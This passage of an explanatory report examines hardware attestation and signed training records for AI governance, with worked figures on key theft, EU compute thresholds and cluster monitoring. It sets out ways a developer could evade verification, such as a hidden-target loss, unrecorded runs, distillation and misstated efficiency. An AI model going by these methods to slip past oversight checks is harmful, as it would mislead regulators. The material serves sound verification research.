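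Neither measure helps if someone tampered with the hardware before installing the enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests using a supply chain that the verifier trusts for the monitoring devices in data centers, and routinely inspecting a random sample of the enclosures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also need signs of tampering to look for, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy if the chips were tamper-evident from the start.

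Random inspection is more likely to detect widespread tampering than the theft of a single key. If inspectors examine 100 of a data center's 1,000 servers, they have an 88% chance of including at least one tampered server when 20 have been tampered with, but only a 10% chance when just one has. One stolen key could be enough to sign a false record of a small fine-tuning run.

Inspectors could improve their odds by using the records to choose which servers to examine. Each of Intel's certificates is specific to a processor, so if inspectors noted at installation which certificate belonged to which server, they could later examine the server identified by an important record.

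### What revocation does to earlier records

If a vendor learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate so that verifiers stop relying on it. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates, and its combined result includes the status of NVIDIA's certificates and the reason for any revocation.

A signature still matches its public key after the key's certificate is revoked. Suppose a processor signs a training record in March, someone steals its key in June, and Intel revokes the certificate in September. The thief could have signed a false record in July and dated it March, and the signatures would not show which record was genuine.

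The verifier can still trust the genuine record if independent evidence shows that it existed before the theft. A trustworthy public log that accepted the record in March would show this, as would a dated result that Intel's attestation service signed for it then. The verifier also has to know when the theft happened, but the vendor may know only when someone discovered it.

A date is less helpful if the problem is a firmware flaw. The flaw already existed in March, even if nobody reported it until June, so someone could have exploited it during the run. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the company responds to such flaws by releasing corrected components, which operators must install before their machines can attest that they are up to date. That works for a service that is still running, but a training run that ended in March can't attest again. The verifier has to decide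 whether anyone is likely to have exploited the flaw, or ask the builder to repeat the run.

The number of affected records depends on the key's position in the chain. Revoking the certificate of one GPU casts doubt on the runs that used it, while revoking a certificate higher up affects every GPU beneath it. AMD also offers cloud providers a signing key derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each provider. This key identifies the provider rather than the individual chip, so its theft could affect records from many of the provider's machines. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Amazon used this kind of key.

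A record could survive the loss of one key if two independent keys had signed the same training hashes. A quote from the processor and another from a separate TPM would work if no one person could tamper with both. A virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine would not add this protection, because the verifier relies on the processor's signature to trust the virtual TPM's key.

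## What a regulator can conclude from a signed training record

A training record passes every check if the signatures are valid, nobody has stolen a key, and the measured program hashed the same files it trained on. According to Aguirre and Millet, a verifier can then attest that fine-tuning with AICert "did not incorporate copyrighted data, and did not introduce any backdoors". Mithril Security's technical documentation for the same tool claims only that specific code ran on some data.

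A signed training record doesn't by itself show that a model is free of backdoors or was trained without copyrighted material. Poisoned data is a common way to plant a backdoor, and Aguirre and Millet list the detection of poisoned models and datasets as unfinished work. To rule out copyrighted material, someone would have to search the dataset and establish who holds the rights to its contents, then do the same for the base model's training data. AICert's sample job trains TinyLlama on 2,000 more examples, but the record doesn't cover the data TinyLlama had already learned from, which could include copyrighted material even if the 2,000 examples don't.

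### What was in the data

A regulator who has the dataset can hash it to confirm that it matches the training record, then search it. If the data is private, the builder can instead run a regulator-approved test inside protected hardware, which signs the result. If the signed result contains the same dataset hash as the training record, the result applies to the data the model was trained on.

For example, publishers might supply passages from 10,000 books, and the program might look for any run of 50 words that also occurs in the dataset. A signed result of zero matches is good evidence that the dataset doesn't contain those passages word for word. It doesn't rule out translations, paraphrases or books that nobody supplied. A result of 400 matches wouldn't prove infringement either, because the builder may have bought a license. TAIBOM's signed dataset descriptions include the license, but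 the signature only shows who made the claim. Safronov and colleagues caution that "trusted" in their system doesn't necessarily mean secure.

A builder could also disguise forbidden data, for instance by encoding biological sequences as ordinary text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the dataset's statistics with those of normal text, tracing random samples to their sources, and having an AI model inspect the data, though it says each method has limitations. It mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, so private tests of this general kind are already possible.

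### Whether the code really trained the model

A builder could obtain a genuine record without training anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "training" code that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. The builder could have produced those values elsewhere, from any data. Every hash in the record would be correct, and only someone who examined the code or the data would notice the substitution.

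One defense is to require every training program to have the same structure. One part computes the loss, a measure of the model's error on a batch of data. Another computes the gradient of that loss, and a short update rule u then changes the weights:

new weights = old weights + u(all gradients so far).

The regulator can check the gradient by using its own function instead of the builder's, and can limit the update rule to a few thousand characters. The program can then no longer directly copy in finished weights.

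A program with the required structure could still use a loss that ignores the declared data. Suppose the builder defines the loss as half the squared distance between the current weights W and a hidden target T. The gradient is then W − T, so each step with learning rate r multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − r. If r is 0.1, 50 steps remove 99.5% of the distance, whatever the declared data contains.

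A careful reader would probably find this in a short program but might miss it in a long one. AICert largely avoids the problem by accepting only Axolotl, a public program that many people can inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests storing submitted programs so that investigators can examine them later with better tools, which might deter a builder who could fool today's tools.

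### Whether other runs went unrecorded

A valid record shows that one run took place. The builder may have made 20 others and shown the regulator only the most presentable.

To expose missing records, trusted software on each chip could count the records it signs, using storage in which the count can only go up. The regulator would send a nonce and receive a signed count. If the count is 57 and the builder has handed over 56 records, one is missing.

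This works only if the chip can't run without the counting software. Otherwise, the builder could start the machine with ordinary software, train a model and leave the count unchanged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes firmware that makes it infeasible to switch off secure boot. Another option it gives is a chip that loses some functions unless someone regularly confirms receiving the chip's records.

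Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that a host with enough privileges can reset or forge the GPU's counters.

### Which model people are using

Users who reach a model only through a website can't hash its weights, but *PAL*M* can sign a record that links each answer to those weights. Users can then check that the training record lists the same weights.

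Hashing the weights takes time. For an 8-billion-weight model, answering a single question took 43 seconds with the signed record and 15 seconds without it. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with the record and 227 without it. The added time was about the same because one record covered the whole session.

A builder could still give the regulator signed answers from the recorded model and serve everyone else a different model. The regulator could guard against this by posing as an ordinary customer or by requiring the builder to give every user a signed record.

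*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a method for checking both fine-tuning and a model's answers without a confidential GPU. The company that runs the model saves intermediate results at regular points and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks a block of the computation, such as four layers over three training steps. A trusted processor recomputes that block from the saved results, so the customer can check the work without seeing the weights. Like other spot checks, this can miss a small amount of cheating, and it protects only customers who ask for the checks.

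### How a builder could stay below a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on the providers of such models. The Act's recitals count pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward that total.

Take a builder with 10,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and suppose that training achieves 40% of that. The cluster then performs about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day and would pass the threshold on day 29. Over 60 days, the builder uses the cluster as follows:

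| Use | Days | GPU-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without a record | 20 | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Training with a record | 24 | 240,000 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| Serving customers | 16 | 160,000 | not training |

The recorded run is below the threshold, but the recorded and unrecorded runs together total 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If the recorded run started from the unrecorded run's weights, a careful regulator would notice that those weights had no record of their own.

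The builder could avoid this by using the hidden model to write training texts, then training a new model on them from random starting weights. The new model's record would look complete. Training on another model's output is called distillation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the known loopholes in compute thresholds. Others include enlarging a model after training and shifting computation from training to use.

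If a chip inventory shows that the builder has 10,000 H100s, the regulator knows that 600,000 GPU-days were available, of which the record explains only 240,000. The other 360,000 would be enough for another 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The builder could therefore have exceeded the threshold, but the inventory doesn't prove that it did. To rule that out, the regulator would have to confirm what the GPUs were doing for about 311,000 of the unexplained GPU-days, since the remaining 49,000 would be too few to take the total past 10^25.

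The calculation also depends on how efficiently the builder trains. Suppose the recorded run achieved 50% of top speed, but the builder claims 40%. The run then needed only 192,000 GPU-days, and the builder can use the false claim to hide the other 48,000. At 50% of top speed, those 48,000 GPU-days are enough for 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which takes the total just over the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming a high efficiency for this reason, but notes that efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

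### What monitoring would add

To account for the other GPU-days, the regulator needs evidence of how the builder used the chips. Cloud companies already collect some of this evidence for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested these programs against builders who disguise their training as other work.

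Research on this problem is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an H200 draws, including when training is hidden within work declared as serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering or leaving a cluster, so that inspectors have raw evidence to compare with the builder's declarations. Monfared and colleagues send the GPU timed puzzles, since a GPU doing hidden work should answer late. They describe the results as indicators of use rather than proof.

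None of these methods covers chips that the regulator doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 58 days.

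### A run on thousands of GPUs

Published examples of attested training use far less computation than the EU threshold. The largest so far may be those in *PAL*M*, which trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights on a single H100, although companies could have done larger runs without publishing them. The GPT-2 run took less than seven hours, so even at the GPU's top speed it would have performed only about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, 1/400,000 of the threshold.

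*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how several GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine, but a large run needs many such machines. The builder's 10,000 GPUs would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. With one virtual machine per server, the evidence would include 1,250 processor quotes and 10,000 GPU reports.

The verifier also needs to know that no other machine took part. Each approved machine could check a new machine's evidence before giving it the keys to the cluster's traffic, and the training record would then list every member. Without such a list, the builder could add machines that don't log their work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could also pass averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. Two runs that each seemed to be below the threshold would then be one run above it.

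If each server fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 1,250 servers will have about 27 failures in a 24-day run. Training programs therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which they can resume. Restarting a virtual machine clears its runtime registers, so the training record has to consist of segments. Each segment would list the hashes of the checkpoint it loaded and the checkpoint it saved, so the verifier can join the segments by matching these hashes.

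After a restart, the dataset's hash also has to resume from its value at the checkpoint. In the earlier toy example of PAL*M's multiset hash, with the prime 101, three records hashed to 7, 20 and 33 and gave a final value of 75. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint after two records, when the value is 39, then reads the third and crashes. After the restart, it reads the third record again. If it continues from the value it had at the crash, it counts that record twice and ends with 51. If it continues from the 39 saved in the checkpoint, it correctly ends with 75.

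A builder could also train several continuations from the same checkpoint and keep the one it liked best. The segments it kept would still form a record with no gaps. A regulator could detect the missing segments from a count of all signed segments, provided the machines had signed the discarded ones too and the count was stored where the builder couldn't reset it.

A multiset hash can cover a dataset divided among servers. But large models are often split across servers too, so some servers read the text and others receive only intermediate results. O'Gara and colleagues list dataset verification under these conditions as an open research question. If several servers work on the same record, exactly one must count it. The servers that never see the text need evidence that their inputs came from approved machines.

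*PAL*M* also leaves open what to do when some machines in the cluster are corrupt.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. An annex lists what the documentation must cover, and attestation could support some of those items.

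| Required information | What attestation could add | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Type, origin and selection of the training data | The hash of the exact dataset and signed results of tests on it | How the builder obtained the data and whether it had the right to use it |
| Training methods and main design choices | Hashes of the code and settings | The reasons for the choices |
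| Computation used and training time | A figure from measured software for each recorded run | Computation in unrecorded runs |
| Known or estimated energy use | A signed estimate | The accuracy of the estimate |

Providers, including those of open-source models, must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. None of these duties requires a signed record from hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The US reporting rule came from an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and the UK's approach is voluntary.

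The AI Office could still use a signed record to check that the source code it receives from a provider is the code that trained the model. The Act lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, when it evaluates the provider's compliance.

### Treaties, supporters and sceptics

An AI treaty would require governments to check claims by rivals who may be determined to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include cryptographic proofs of training.

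Supporters value attestation because it could let a country or company prove what it did without revealing its models or data. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rivals who can verify each other's restraint have less reason to race. They also suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need to extend export controls on AI chips to more countries, although governments might demand extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that security features inside the chip can observe the computation directly, whereas external sensors detect only indirect signs of it, such as power use.

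But according to the same report, current chips are probably not secure enough. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Software updates can't fix every flaw, and the report estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Monfared and colleagues are also sceptical, because attackers have repeatedly broken protected environments on processors.

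Some sceptics also doubt the alternatives. A verifier could rerun parts of the declared training, but this requires mutually trusted computers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that built-in compute meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to be in enough chips. Another objection is political, that governments could use the same mechanisms to monitor lawful work.

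The case for attestation is stronger in domestic regulation than in a treaty, particularly when a company rents its machines from an independent cloud provider and has agreed to be inspected. A regulator could already ask for a signed record of a small fine-tuning run and test the dataset identified in it. A treaty would have to cover runs on thousands of GPUs, and its inspectors would have to find undeclared runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power, and better training records wouldn't help that search.

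*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats chip security as one of six layers of verification. Another layer is a whistleblower program, which needs no new technology. An engineer who worked on the unrecorded 20-day run could report it even if every signed record was in order.
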